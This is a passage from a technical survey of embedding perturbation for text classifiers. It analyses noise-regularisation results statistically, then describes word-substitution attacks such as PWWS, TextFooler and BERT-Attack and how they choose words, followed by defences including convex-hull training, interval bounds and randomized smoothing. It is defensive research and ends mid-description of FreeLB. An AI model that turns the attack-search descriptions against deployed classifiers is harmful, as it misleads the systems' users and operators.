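| Word dropout | drops "superb", with UNK at (0.3, 0.1, 0.2) | (0.3, 0.1, 0.2) | (1, 0.5, −2) |
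| Semantic dropout | drops the first dimension | (0, −1.25, 0) | (0, 0.625, −2.5) |
| Gaussian adversarial | same draw as Gaussian | (2.06, −0.93, 0) | (0.90, 0.52, −2.18) |
| Bernoulli adversarial | same draw as Bernoulli | (2.5, −1.25, 0) | (1.25, 0.625, 0) |

In the last row, the limit is 2 × 3 × 0.2 = 1.2 changes, so the search stops after the second change. It drops the third number of "acting" and restores the second number of "superb".

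The sorting order is odd because starting with the smallest gradients uses up the allowed changes on the entries that matter least. By the straight-line estimate, and ignoring the division by p, the two changes in the example increase the loss by 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4. Starting with the largest gradients would increase it by 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2. Zhang and Yang took the procedure from Park, Park and colleagues, who tested it on images in *Adversarial Dropout for Supervised and Semi-Supervised Learning* (2017). The pseudocode in that paper also sorts in ascending order. The order may be a mistake in the write-up, but if the code follows it, the perturbation is much weaker than it could be.

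Zhang and Yang also set a loose limit on the number of changes to the random mask. Park and colleagues wanted the adversarial mask to stay very close to the random one, but with p = 0.8, Zhang and Yang allowed about as many changes as an average random mask has dropped numbers.

### Multiplicative and additive noise

In the example, the third number of "superb" stays at zero under every method except word dropout, because multiplying zero by anything gives zero. That number also has the largest gradient in the sentence, so an attacker would most want to change it. Learned embeddings probably contain few exact zeros, but multiplicative noise also barely changes numbers close to zero.

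Additive noise moves every coordinate by a similar amount, whatever its value. In *Dropout*, Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) point out that multiplying a number by Gaussian noise with mean 1 is the same as adding noise proportional to that number. With σ = 0.1, multiplication gives the three numbers for "superb" noise with standard deviations of 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Zhang and Yang write that they "add" the noise matrix, but their formula multiplies by it. Miyato and colleagues added their perturbations, and NEFTune, a later method for chat models, also adds its noise.

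Like dropout, multiplicative noise penalises a weight less when its input is small. If a linear model with weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ takes the embedding of "superb" as input, additive noise with variance 0.01 adds 0.01 × (w₁² + w₂² + w₃²) to the average squared error. Multiplicative noise with the same variance adds 0.01 × (4w₁² + w₂²), so it does not penalise w₃, whose input is 0.

An adversarial step is also weaker when it is multiplicative. The multiplicative step in the table moves the embeddings by a total length of about 0.15 and increases the loss by about 0.1. An additive step of the same length would increase the loss by about 0.21, and would change the third number of "superb" the most.

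Multiplicative noise has the advantage of growing with the embeddings, so the model can't weaken its effect by making them larger. Training therefore doesn't need the normalisation that Miyato and colleagues used.

### Classifiers and datasets

Zhang and Yang used six datasets:

- MR has 10,662 sentences from film reviews, which the classifier sorts into positive and negative. Miyato and colleagues call it Rotten Tomatoes.
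- SST2 has 9,613 film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, also positive or negative.
- CR has 3,775 sentences from customer reviews, with the same two classes.
- TREC has 5,952 questions in six classes, such as questions about people or places.
- RE has 10,717 sentences in 19 classes, which describe how two things in the sentence are related.
- TrecQA has 53,417 pairs of questions and possible answers, and the task is to find the relevant answers.

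For the first five, they used the multichannel classifier from *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification* (Kim, 2014). It slides filters over windows of three, four and five words, keeps each filter's strongest response, and turns these responses into class probabilities. "Multichannel" means it keeps two copies of each embedding, one fixed and one that changes in training. The embeddings came from word2vec, trained on 100 billion words of news. For TrecQA, they used a different convolutional network with fixed embeddings.

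Zhang and Yang tried σ at 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, and p at 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. They trained each setting five times, or ten times for TrecQA, and averaged the scores. They chose the best setting on held-out development data, or by cross-validation where a dataset had none.

The same σ produces a much larger change with Gaussian noise than with adversarial training. Gaussian noise typically changes every multiplier by about σ, while adversarial training, according to its formula, moves the whole matrix by a total length of σ. An average SST2 sentence has 19 words and 19 × 300 = 5,700 multipliers, so the Gaussian noise is about √5,700, or 75, times as long. If the largest adversarial step were spread evenly, it would change each number by only about 0.13%. To first order, both methods typically change the loss by σ‖g‖, but random noise lowers it as often as it raises it.

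### Results

The table gives accuracy in percent for the first four datasets, F1 for RE, and mean average precision for TrecQA. F1 combines the share of predicted relations that are correct with the share of true relations found. Mean average precision is higher when relevant answers rank above irrelevant ones.

| Perturbation | MR | SST2 | CR | TREC | RE | TrecQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 84.4 | 92.6 | 82.7 | 77.6 ± 2.0 |
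| Gaussian | 81.1 | 87.0 | 84.5 | 92.5 | 82.7 | 77.5 ± 3.0 |
| Bernoulli | 80.7 | 86.8 | 84.6 | 92.5 | 82.7 | 77.6 ± 2.4 |
| Adversarial | 81.1 | 86.8 | 84.8 | 92.8 | 82.8 | 78.0 ± 0.5 |
| Word dropout | 80.8 | 87.2 | 84.3 | 92.6 | 82.6 | 77.4 ± 3.0 |
| Semantic dropout | 81.1 | 87.2 | 84.4 | 92.6 | 83.0 | 77.6 ± 3.3 |
| Gaussian adversarial | 80.8 | 87.3 | 84.2 | 92.5 | 82.7 | 78.6 ± 2.2 |
| Bernoulli adversarial | 80.8 | 87.5 | 84.5 | 92.9 | 82.6 | 73.7 ± 0.6 |

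Adversarial training was the only method that beat the baseline on every dataset, by 0.1 to 0.4 points, and Zhang and Yang call it the safest choice. Semantic dropout gained up to 0.5 points and never scored below the baseline. Zhang and Yang also mark Gaussian adversarial noise as never worse than the baseline, although it scored 0.2 points lower on CR and 0.1 lower on TREC.

Bernoulli adversarial noise had the largest gain on SST2, 0.8 points, but lowered the TrecQA score by 3.9 points, from 77.6 to 73.7. (The paper's summary column gives the loss as 3.6, which doesn't match these scores.) Ordinary Bernoulli noise also drops numbers but left the TrecQA score unchanged, so the loss probably came from how the adversarial version selects which numbers to drop.

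Kim had reported 88.1% on SST2 for the same type of classifier without noise on the embeddings, which is higher than any score in the table, but he trained on labelled phrases as well as sentences, which made his training set about ten times as large. Zhang and Yang list only 9,613 examples, so they may have used sentences alone. Kim's classifier also has dropout just before its output layer, which he found improved accuracy by a relative 2% to 4%. If Zhang and Yang kept it, their baseline already had a good regulariser, which left less overfitting for embedding noise to reduce.

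### Are the differences larger than chance?

Most of the gains amount to very few test examples. SST2's standard test set has 1,821 sentences, so adversarial training's 0.1-point gain is about two sentences. TREC has 500 test questions, so the method's 0.2-point gain there is one question.

A test set is only a sample of the sentences a classifier might meet, and another sample would give a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for this sampling error, where a is the accuracy and n the number of test examples:

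standard error = √(a(1 − a)/n)

The standard error of the SST2 baseline's accuracy is √(0.867 × 0.133/1,821), or about 0.8 percentage points, as large as the biggest gain on that dataset. For TREC it is about 1.2 points. If the two classifiers had separate test sets, the standard error of the difference on SST2 would be √2 times as large, or about 1.1 points.

But both classifiers saw the same sentences, and they probably found many of the same ones difficult. A paired test takes this into account. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, describe McNemar's test, which looks only at the examples that one classifier gets right and the other gets wrong. If b is the number that only the new classifier gets right and c the number that only the old one gets right, the statistic is

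(b − c)²/(b + c)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level.

A gain of 0.8 points on SST2 is a net gain of about 15 sentences. If the new classifier corrected 36 of the baseline's errors and made 21 new ones, the statistic would be 15²/57 = 3.9, just enough to be significant. If it corrected 58 errors and made 43 new ones, the gain would be the same but the statistic would be 15²/101 = 2.2. Zhang and Yang don't give the predictions for individual sentences, so readers can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

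Card and colleagues estimated that a new classifier would need to beat the best SST2 classifier of 2020, which scored 97.2%, by about 1.02 points to have an 80% chance of a significant result. That figure doesn't apply directly to Zhang and Yang's comparison. Classifiers that make more errors can differ on more examples, which makes a gain harder to detect, but two versions of the same classifier may agree more often than two unrelated ones, which would make it easier.

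Accuracy also varies by chance between training runs, because random starting weights and dropout produce a different classifier each time. Zhang and Wallace (2015), in *A Sensitivity Analysis of (and Practitioners' Guide to) Convolutional Neural Networks*, repeated the cross-validation of a similar classifier 100 times without changing anything. Its accuracy ranged from 85.03% to 85.90% on SST2, from 80.69% to 81.56% on MR, and from 82.95% to 84.56% on CR. These ranges are wider than any gain Zhang and Yang found on the same datasets.

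Zhang and Wallace's figures are the extremes of 100 repetitions, however, and an average of five runs should vary less than a single run. But each of their figures was already an average over ten trained classifiers. Zhang and Yang report the variation between runs only for TrecQA, so it's hard to say how much of their SST2 gain could come from random variation in training.

Averaging five runs does not reduce the noise from the choice of test sentences. It would have worked better with a paired comparison. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that combining pairing with averaging lets controlled experiments on language models detect differences several times smaller.

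On TrecQA, the gains of 0.4 points from adversarial training and 1.0 from Gaussian adversarial noise are well within the baseline's fluctuation of ±2.0. Bernoulli adversarial noise lowered the score enough that the top of its range, 74.3, is below the bottom of the baseline's, 75.6. This is the clearest difference in the whole comparison.

The best evidence for adversarial training is that it beat the baseline on all six datasets. If it had no effect and each dataset were a coin toss, the probability of this would be 1/64, or 1.6%. The probability that at least one of seven such methods would do so is about 10%, assuming that the methods are independent. They aren't quite, because they share a baseline, and a baseline score that was low by chance would make them all look better. This is weak evidence for a small gain in clean accuracy. It is consistent with the larger gains that Miyato and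 colleagues found with additive perturbations on longer texts.

### Continuous noise and dropped units

Zhang and Yang compared Gaussian with Bernoulli noise, and Gaussian adversarial with Bernoulli adversarial noise. They concluded that continuous (Gaussian) noise did as well as or slightly better than dropping units (Bernoulli). They suggested that these tasks depend on particular words, and that zeroing parts of those words' embeddings may be too aggressive and prevent the network from learning from them.

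Their other explanation comes from Srivastava and colleagues and concerns entropy, which measures how unpredictable a random quantity is. A dropout multiplier can take only two values, while a Gaussian multiplier with the same mean and variance can take any value and has the highest entropy that mean and variance allow. Srivastava and colleagues found that replacing dropout with Gaussian noise reduced the error on handwritten digits from 1.08% to 0.95%, and on small photographs from 12.6% to 12.5%. They considered these results preliminary.

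The scores only partly support the conclusion. Gaussian noise scored 0.4 points higher than Bernoulli noise on MR and 0.2 higher on SST2, but 0.1 lower on CR and TrecQA. Gaussian adversarial noise did worse than Bernoulli adversarial noise on SST2, CR and TREC, and its advantage comes almost entirely from TrecQA.

The comparison also confounds the type of noise with its strength. Srivastava and colleagues gave both types the same variance by setting σ to √((1 − p)/p), which is 0.5 for p = 0.8. Zhang and Yang's weakest dropout, with p = 0.95, corresponds to a σ of 0.23, but the largest σ they tried for Gaussian noise was 0.1. Their Gaussian noise therefore always had less than a fifth of the variance of their dropout. If their dropout was too strong, weaker dropout might have done just as well as Gaussian noise.

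### Gains with less training data

Zhang and Yang also trained on different fractions of the SST2 training set. The improvement over the baseline generally grew as the fraction shrank. This is consistent with the noise reducing overfitting, since a network can more easily memorise a small training set. Srivastava and colleagues saw a similar pattern with dropout, which helped less on a collection of over 200,000 news articles than on images and speech. They thought this might be because overfitting is not a serious problem with so much data.

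The effect of dataset size is less clear across different datasets. CR is the smallest of the six, but no method gained more than 0.4 points on it, while five of the seven methods gained at least 0.3 points on SST2, which is two and a half times as large. These datasets also differ in type of text and task difficulty, so the experiment within SST2 is the better test of whether the amount of data matters.

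## 2018 to 2021: word-substitution attacks and what a norm bound assumes

Zhang and Yang measured only clean accuracy, so their comparison did not test robustness to attacks. Three word-substitution attacks published in 2019 and 2020, PWWS, TextFooler and BERT-Attack, became standard tests of text classifiers. On film reviews, they cut classifiers' accuracy from around 85–90% to below 14% by changing a few words in every hundred. Embedding-space adversarial training trains a model to withstand small changes to its embeddings, but these attacks replace whole words. Several groups therefore tried to match the training perturbations to these attacks.

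### How the attacks choose words

All three attacks work roughly like the film-review example in the background section. They estimate how much each word matters by removing or hiding it, then replace words one at a time until the model's answer changes. They need the model's scores but not its weights. They differ mainly in how they rank words and where they find replacements.

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) introduced PWWS, an attack that replaces words with synonyms from WordNet. It first finds the best synonym for each word, then ranks the words by combining how much that synonym lowers the correct class's probability with how much replacing the word with an unknown-word placeholder lowers it. PWWS also swaps names for other names of the same type, such as one place for another.

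*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) presents TextFooler, which ranks words by deleting them. It takes candidate replacements for each word from up to 50 of its neighbours in an embedding space built for finding synonyms. A replacement must have the same part of speech, and the new sentence must be similar enough to the old one, as measured by a separate network.

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses an ordinary BERT model to propose replacement words that fit the context. Antonyms often fit the same context, so for sentiment tasks the attack uses a dictionary to filter them out.

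The table gives some of the results. AG's News contains news articles in four classes, and MR is the set of film-review snippets that Zhang and Yang also used.

| Attack | Classifier | Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy under attack | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | CNN | IMDB | 86.6% | 5.5% | 3.8% |
| PWWS | LSTM | IMDB | 84.9% | 2.0% | 3.4% |
| PWWS | CNN | AG's News | 90.6% | 56.7% | 16.8% |
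| TextFooler | BERT | MR | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% |
| TextFooler | BERT | IMDB | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% |
| TextFooler | BERT | AG's News | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% |
| BERT-Attack | BERT | IMDB | 90.9% | 11.4% | 4.4% |
| BERT-Attack | BERT | AG's News | 94.2% | 10.6% | 15.4% |

BERT-Attack also needed fewer queries than TextFooler on IMDB, 454 per review instead of 1,134.

Word-substitution attacks reduce accuracy mostly through their search for which words to change and what to replace them with. When Ren and colleagues replaced words with random synonyms, the CNN still classified 45.4% of the IMDB reviews correctly, although 22% of the words had changed. When Jin and colleagues had TextFooler pick words at random instead of ranking them, BERT's accuracy on MR was 68.3% instead of 11.5%. Similarly, adversarial perturbations of embeddings do more damage than random ones.

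Some of the altered texts no longer mean quite the same thing. In one of PWWS's successful attacks, "this movie was funny as hell" became "this movie was laughable as hell", and the model's prediction changed from positive to negative, though a human might hesitate over the new sentence too. Human judges gave TextFooler's altered MR snippets the same label as the originals 92% of the time. Accuracy under attack therefore probably makes a classifier look a little worse than it is, but changes in meaning can't explain a fall from 86% to 11.5%.

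### Why a norm bound fits these attacks badly

Suppose a text has 44 words and an attacker replaces 13 of them, each with a word at distance D in the embedding space. The squared distances add up, so the whole sequence moves by √13 × D, or about 3.6D. A norm bound on the whole text has to be at least that large to include this attack.

But a bound of 3.6D also permits very different changes. One word could move by 3.6D, far past its synonyms, while the other 43 stay still. Or all 44 words could each move by about 0.54D in any direction, which is too short to reach a replacement at distance D. Gradient-based training searches for the change that raises the loss most, which may have little to do with replacing words.

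In practice, trainers have used much smaller bounds, such as Miyato and colleagues' ε = 5. In their baseline, the cosine distance between "good" and "bad" corresponds to a Euclidean distance of about 13.6 for normalised embeddings of typical length. If each of the attacker's replacements were that far from the original word, 13 of them would move the text by about 49, almost ten times the bound.

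A trainer could instead bound the perturbation to each word separately and make each bound wide enough to reach the word's synonyms. A two-dimensional sketch, with invented positions and "superb" at the origin, shows the problem with this.

| Word | Position | Distance from "superb" |
|---|---|---|
| marvellous | (3, 1) | 3.16 |
| excellent | (1, 3) | 3.16 |
| mediocre | (0.5, 2.5) | 2.55 |
| dreadful | (2, −1) | 2.24 |

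A circle of radius 3.2 around "superb" contains both synonyms, but it also contains "mediocre" and "dreadful". A classifier trained to give the same answer everywhere in that circle would have to treat a superb film and a dreadful one alike. A circle of radius 2 contains none of the four words, so the training never covers an actual replacement. Any circle large enough to contain a synonym also contains the antonym, because the antonym is closer to "superb". Real embeddings can have the same problem, as "good" and "bad" did in Miyato and colleagues' baseline.

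If a model gave all synonyms the same embedding, it would also merge words with opposite meanings, because chains of near-synonyms can link them. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) found that in a vocabulary of 50,000 words, merging every word with its neighbours, their neighbours and so on would put 19,122 words into a single group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

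### Perturbations towards existing words

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, kept the limit on size but restricted the directions. For a word with embedding w, they took its ten nearest neighbours w₁ to w₁₀ and computed the unit vector pointing towards each:

dₖ = (wₖ − w)/‖wₖ − w‖

The perturbation of the word is a weighted sum of these directions:

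r = α₁d₁ + … + α₁₀d₁₀

The weights come from one gradient step, α = εg/‖g‖, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights of all the words in the text. Each entry of g is the slope of the loss in the direction of one neighbour, so the neighbours that would raise the loss fastest get the largest weights.

In the sketch above, suppose the gradient of the loss at "superb" is (0.1, −0.5), and the method uses only the directions towards "marvellous" and "dreadful". The slopes in those directions are −0.06 and 0.31, which give weights of −0.20ε and 0.98ε. The perturbation therefore goes mostly towards "dreadful" and slightly away from "marvellous".

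The restriction made perturbations readable as word substitutions. In a positive review, the largest perturbation of "better" pointed towards "worse". With unrestricted perturbations, the closest matching substitutions were often meaningless, such as replacing the end-of-text marker with "Analyze".

Sato and colleagues mostly saw small gains in clean accuracy, although they had expected some loss. The table gives test error for their own implementations.

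| Dataset | No perturbation | Any direction | Towards existing words |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 7.05% | 6.12% | 6.08% |
| Elec | 6.24% | 5.94% | 5.58% |
| RCV1 | 12.01% | 10.93% | 10.07% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 17.36% | 15.84% | 14.24% |
| DBpedia | 0.94% | 0.92% | 0.99% |

The gain on IMDB is about ten reviews out of 25,000. The gain on Rotten Tomatoes is larger, but the test set has only 1,066 snippets, so the sampling error is about 1.1 points. On IMDB, perturbing words towards randomly picked neighbours gave an error of 6.69%, hardly better than the 6.74% from random directions, so aiming at real words helped little without the gradient.

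They did not measure accuracy under attack, and the method has two weaknesses as a defence. It moves words a limited distance instead of all the way to a replacement, and the neighbours it moves them towards can be antonyms, as with "better" and "worse". Pushing antonyms apart may help clean accuracy, but a word-substitution attacker is supposed to preserve the meaning, so training against moves from "better" towards "worse" prepares the model for a substitution the attacker is not supposed to make.

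### The convex hull of a word's synonyms

Fitting the region more closely to a word's synonyms requires a list of them. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex region that contains them all, and every point in it is a weighted average of those points. In the sketch, the hull of "superb", "marvellous" and "excellent" is a triangle that excludes both "mediocre" and "dreadful". Weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 give the point (1.8, 1.4) inside it. The triangle has an area of 4, while the smallest circle centred on "superb" that reaches both synonyms has an area of about 31.

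The difference is far greater in real embedding spaces. The convex hull of a word and eight synonyms has at most eight dimensions, while a ball in a 300-dimensional space has 300.

#### Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble

*Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) introduced DNE, which trains on random points from such hulls. DNE draws each point's weights from a Dirichlet distribution, so they are non-negative and add up to 1. A parameter controls how mixed the points are. When it is near zero, almost all the weight falls on one word, which imitates a real substitution. When it is very high, every point is close to the average of all the synonyms.

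DNE then takes several gradient steps on the weights to find points with higher loss. Because the weights always add up to 1, the search stays in the hull and needs no projection. Updating the model also moves the embeddings of all the synonyms in the mixture together, instead of only that of the word in the text.

When classifying a new text, DNE again replaces each word with a random mixture, runs 16 such copies through the model, and averages the predictions. If an attacker has replaced "superb" with "marvellous", DNE samples from the synonyms of "marvellous", some of which aren't synonyms of "superb". DNE therefore also includes synonyms of synonyms during training, with lower weights.

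On IMDB, an undefended LSTM's accuracy fell from 89.8% on clean text to 0.0% under a genetic attack, which keeps a population of altered texts and repeatedly changes and combines them. With DNE, accuracy fell from 88.2% to 77.2%. Zhou and colleagues also tried replacing words with random synonyms in both training and prediction. This preserved clean accuracy, but accuracy under the genetic attack was only 8.1%.

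Removing one component at a time showed which parts mattered. The full method scored 75.4% under the genetic attack in this experiment.

| Component removed | Change in clean accuracy | Change under genetic attack |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms of synonyms | −0.1 | −45.0 |
| Gradient search | +1.6 | −34.6 |
| Joint updates of synonyms | 0.0 | −12.8 |
| Averaging over copies | −0.4 | −9.4 |

The gradient search lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 points but raised accuracy under attack by 34.6 points. In one setting, giving more weight to synonyms of synonyms also lowered clean accuracy, from 85.6% to 81.6%, and raised accuracy under the genetic attack only from 75.6% to 78.2%. The long chains that Jia and colleagues found suggest that this happened because each further step brings in words that are less like the original.

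#### ASCC

Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, also searched the hull, but they wanted the search to end near a real word. Points in the middle of the hull correspond to no word, so training a model to resist them could be wasted effort. Their method, ASCC, subtracts a penalty for the entropy of the synonym weights from the attacker's objective. Entropy is 0 when one synonym has all the weight and highest when all have equal weight, so the penalty pushes the search towards the hull's corners, where the synonyms lie.

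In one experiment, accuracy under PWWS was 61.6% without the penalty and 75.7% with it. Clean accuracy rose too, from 80.6% to 82.2%.

Dong and colleagues also compared the hull with the Euclidean ball from Miyato and colleagues' method and the box-shaped region that Jia and colleagues used. The table gives accuracy under attack on IMDB.

| Training | LSTM, genetic | LSTM, PWWS | CNN, genetic | CNN, PWWS |
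|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.0% | 0.2% | 7.0% | 11.3% |
| Ball | 20.1% | 11.7% | 36.7% | 46.2% |
| Box | 64.7% | 59.6% | 75.0% | 69.5% |
| Convex hull (ASCC) | 79.0% | 77.1% | 78.2% | 76.2% |

Training within a ball helped despite the mismatch, especially for the CNN, but it helped far less than the methods that fit the region to the synonyms. Part of their advantage comes from being given the synonyms the attacker may use, and they differ from ball training in more than the shape of the region.

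Much of ASCC's robustness seems to come from its embeddings. When Dong and colleagues initialised an ordinary LSTM with them and used no other defence, it reached 73.4% accuracy under attack, compared with 7.9% for the undefended model.

### Interval bound propagation

DNE and ASCC search for harmful points and may miss some. Jia and colleagues wanted a guarantee that no permitted combination of substitutions could change the model's answer. The median IMDB review has about 10³¹ permitted versions, too many to test, so they used interval bound propagation, which calculates limits on what the network could output.

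It starts with the smallest box that contains a word and its synonyms, which spans the lowest to the highest value of each coordinate. In the sketch, "superb", "marvellous" and "excellent" fit in a box from 0 to 3 in both directions. The method then computes the lowest and highest value each unit in the next layer could have, and continues layer by layer to the output. If the correct class still has the highest score in the worst case, the model is certified for that text.

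Suppose the model's score for "positive" is x₁ − x₂ + 2.5, and any score above 0 means a positive review. The three words score 2.5, 4.5 and 0.5, so no substitution changes the answer. But the lowest score in the box is 0 − 3 + 2.5 = −0.5, at the corner (0, 3), where there is no word, so the method can't certify this prediction even though it is robust. The method never certifies a prediction that a substitution could change, but its bounds are sometimes too pessimistic, and in a deep network they can loosen with every layer.

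To make the bounds tighter, Jia and colleagues trained the network on a weighted mix of the ordinary loss and the worst-case loss that the intervals allow. They also added a layer that rearranges the word vectors so the boxes fit them more closely. Without this layer, they could certify at most 52.2% of the development reviews.

Each word could be replaced by up to eight neighbours in an embedding space that keeps antonyms apart. At test time, a language model also ruled out replacements that made the text too unlikely. For the best IMDB model, the certificate covered 74.2% of the test reviews, and the model still classified 75.0% correctly under the genetic attack. Its accuracy against the strongest possible attacker must lie between those two numbers, which are only 0.8 percentage points apart.

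The approach lowered clean accuracy from 89% to 81% and made training take two to four times as long. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) applied the same approach to character changes as well as synonyms. The approach has not scaled well to deeper models. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the bounds were too loose to be useful for BERT.

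The guarantee also covers only replacements from the list of neighbours, so it does not apply when an attacker inserts a word, rephrases a sentence, or picks a replacement outside the list, as BERT-Attack can.

### Noise at prediction time

In Bishop's analysis and in Zhang and Yang's experiments, the noise disappears when training ends. The finished model gives one fixed answer per text, and nothing prevents it from being very sensitive in places that the noise did not cover. Randomised smoothing keeps the noise on. It classifies many random versions of the text and returns the most common answer:

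g(x) = the class c with the highest probability that f(T(x)) = c

Here f is the underlying classifier and T(x) is a random version of the text x.

Averaging limits how fast the result can change, for any f. Suppose f has one input and jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0. Averaged over Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, its output becomes a smooth curve with a slope of at most 0.4. If f outputs 1 on 70% of an input's noisy copies, the input would have to move by about 0.52 before that share fell to half. Training with noise gives no such limit without the averaging.

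For two classes, Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ guarantees that the answer stays the same within a Euclidean distance of σ·Φ⁻¹(p). Here p is the share of noisy copies that agree, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved this kind of result for classifiers in 2019, with images in mind. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) builds on it for text by adding noise layers inside the model.

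The guarantee is again a norm bound, so it has the same mismatch with word substitution. To cover the 13 replacements in the earlier example, the radius must be 3.6D. Even if 99% of the copies agree, σ must be about 1.55D. With 256 numbers per embedding, the noise would then move every word about 25 times the distance to its replacement, leaving hardly any meaning for the classifier to use.

#### Random synonyms

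*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) replaces words with random synonyms instead. Its certificate covers any combination of substitutions from a synonym list. The certificate can be computed from the model's outputs alone, so it works for BERT, which interval bounds could not handle.

The certificate depends on how much the distributions of random versions overlap for the original and altered texts. Suppose the model classifies 75% of a review's random versions as positive, and an attacker changes the review in a way that leaves an 80% overlap between the two distributions. The positive share can then fall by at most 20 points, to 55%, so the majority answer is still positive. Because the shares are estimated from a finite sample, the certificate holds only with high probability.

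The overlap shrinks as the attacker changes more words. If it is 95% for each replaced word, 13 replacements may reduce it to 0.95¹³, or 51%. The positive share could then fall by 49 points, so a certificate would require almost every random version to agree. Larger replacement sets increase the overlap but include words with less similar meanings. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, which proposes a competing method, makes this criticism of SAFER and reports that SAFER's clean accuracy fell from 96% to 82% as robustness increased.

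#### Random masks

RanMASK, a method from 2021, doesn't need a synonym list. It makes many copies of a text, hides most of the words in each copy at random, and takes a vote over the classifier's predictions. If a text has 40 words and each copy shows four, an attacker can change any two words in any way, and about 81% of the copies will show neither of them. A label's share of the vote can therefore change by at most about 19 percentage points. With five changed words, the limit is about 43 points.

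This guarantee covers arbitrary replacements, including antonyms, but only up to a certain number of words. The loss in accuracy depends on how much of the text the masks hide. A classifier may identify the topic of a news article from a tenth of its words, but the masks can easily hide the "not" in a short review.

*Text-CRS* (2023) extended smoothing to four kinds of word-level operation by combining random reordering with noise on the embeddings. *CluCERT* (2025) extended it to large language models, using random word substitution.

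#### Training and prediction together

Adding noise at prediction time usually works only if the classifier was also trained with it. *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding* (2020) explains that a random substitution may turn an attacked text back into one the model classifies correctly, or into another it gets wrong. The method therefore also trains on random substitutions, choosing new ones in each pass through the data, so that the model learns to classify more of these variants correctly.

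DNE's training mattered more than its averaging. Accuracy under the genetic attack fell by 34.6 points without the gradient search in training and by 9.4 points without averaging. Averaging also multiplies the compute needed for each prediction, by 16 in DNE.

Random predictions can also make a model look more robust than it is. An attack that compares scores before and after each substitution may follow random fluctuations instead of the effect of the word. This is a form of gradient masking, and an attacker could partly overcome it by averaging over more queries. A certificate avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how well any attack searches.

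### The assumptions compared

*Searching for an Effective Defender* sorts defences by whether they limit perturbations with a norm, need a synonym list, work with any architecture, and combine several predictions. The table below uses similar distinctions and puts the attacks in the first row for comparison. The last column lists the access to the model that a method needs to find or limit harmful changes. The certificates hold even against an attacker who has the weights, as long as the attacker makes only the permitted changes.

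| Family | Size of each change | Number of words changed | Knowledge of synonyms | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-substitution attacks | A full jump to another word | Usually few, but as many as needed | A synonym list or a language model's suggestions | Output scores |
| Adversarial training within a norm bound | Small, in any direction | All, sharing one limit | None | Gradients |
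| Directions towards existing words | Limited, towards or away from neighbours | All, sharing one limit | None, but uses the nearest embeddings | Gradients |
| Convex hull (DNE, ASCC) | Up to a full jump to a synonym | All | Full list | Gradients |
| Interval bound propagation | Anywhere in a box around the synonyms | All | Full list | Every layer |
| Smoothing with random synonyms (SAFER) | A full jump to a listed synonym | All | Full list | Outputs for many random copies |
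| Smoothing with random masks (RanMASK) | Any replacement | Up to a certified number | None | Outputs for many random copies |

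## 2019 to 2022: perturbing embeddings while fine-tuning BERT-type models

While some researchers were tailoring perturbations to word-substitution attacks, others returned to Miyato and colleagues' original aim of better accuracy on ordinary text. By 2019, text classifiers were usually built by fine-tuning, which means taking a large model such as BERT that has already been trained on huge amounts of unlabelled text, replacing its top layer, and continuing to train it on a small labelled dataset. Jiang, He and colleagues (2019) point out in *SMART* that such a large model can easily overfit so little data. RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, has 356 million weights, while some tasks have only a few thousand labelled examples.

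Most of the papers below use GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks. Four of the smaller ones come up repeatedly:

- RTE has 2,500 training examples and asks whether one sentence follows from another.
- MRPC has 3,700 and asks whether two sentences mean the same.
- STS-B has 7,000 and asks how similar two sentences are, on a scale from 1 to 5.
- CoLA has 8,500 and asks whether a sentence is grammatical.

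RTE and MRPC scores are accuracies in percent. The other two are correlations multiplied by 100.

Overfitting on these tasks can be severe. In *Noise Stability Regularization for Improving BERT Fine-tuning* (Hua, Li and colleagues, 2021), BERT-large fine-tuned on RTE classified 95.9% of the training examples correctly but only 70.1% of the development examples. Results also vary a lot between runs that differ only in their random seed. Perturbing embeddings, like other ways of regularising fine-tuning, could therefore help.

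Few of these papers involve an attacker. Jiang and colleagues tested robustness on ANLI, a fixed set of difficult examples, but did not attack the finished model. Later papers attacked models trained with FreeLB, the first method below, and models trained with a variant called FreeLB++.

### FreeLB

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, say they are interested in accuracy on new examples, not security. Adversarial training usually lowers image classifiers' accuracy on unperturbed images, by as much as 10% on CIFAR-10, but earlier work had found that it raised accuracy on text.

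Their method makes better use of the computation in PGD. Ordinary PGD training runs the network forwards and backwards at every search step but trains only on the final perturbation. The same backward passes can supply gradients for the weights at almost no extra cost. FreeLB keeps these gradients. For each batch of texts with embeddings X, it works like this:

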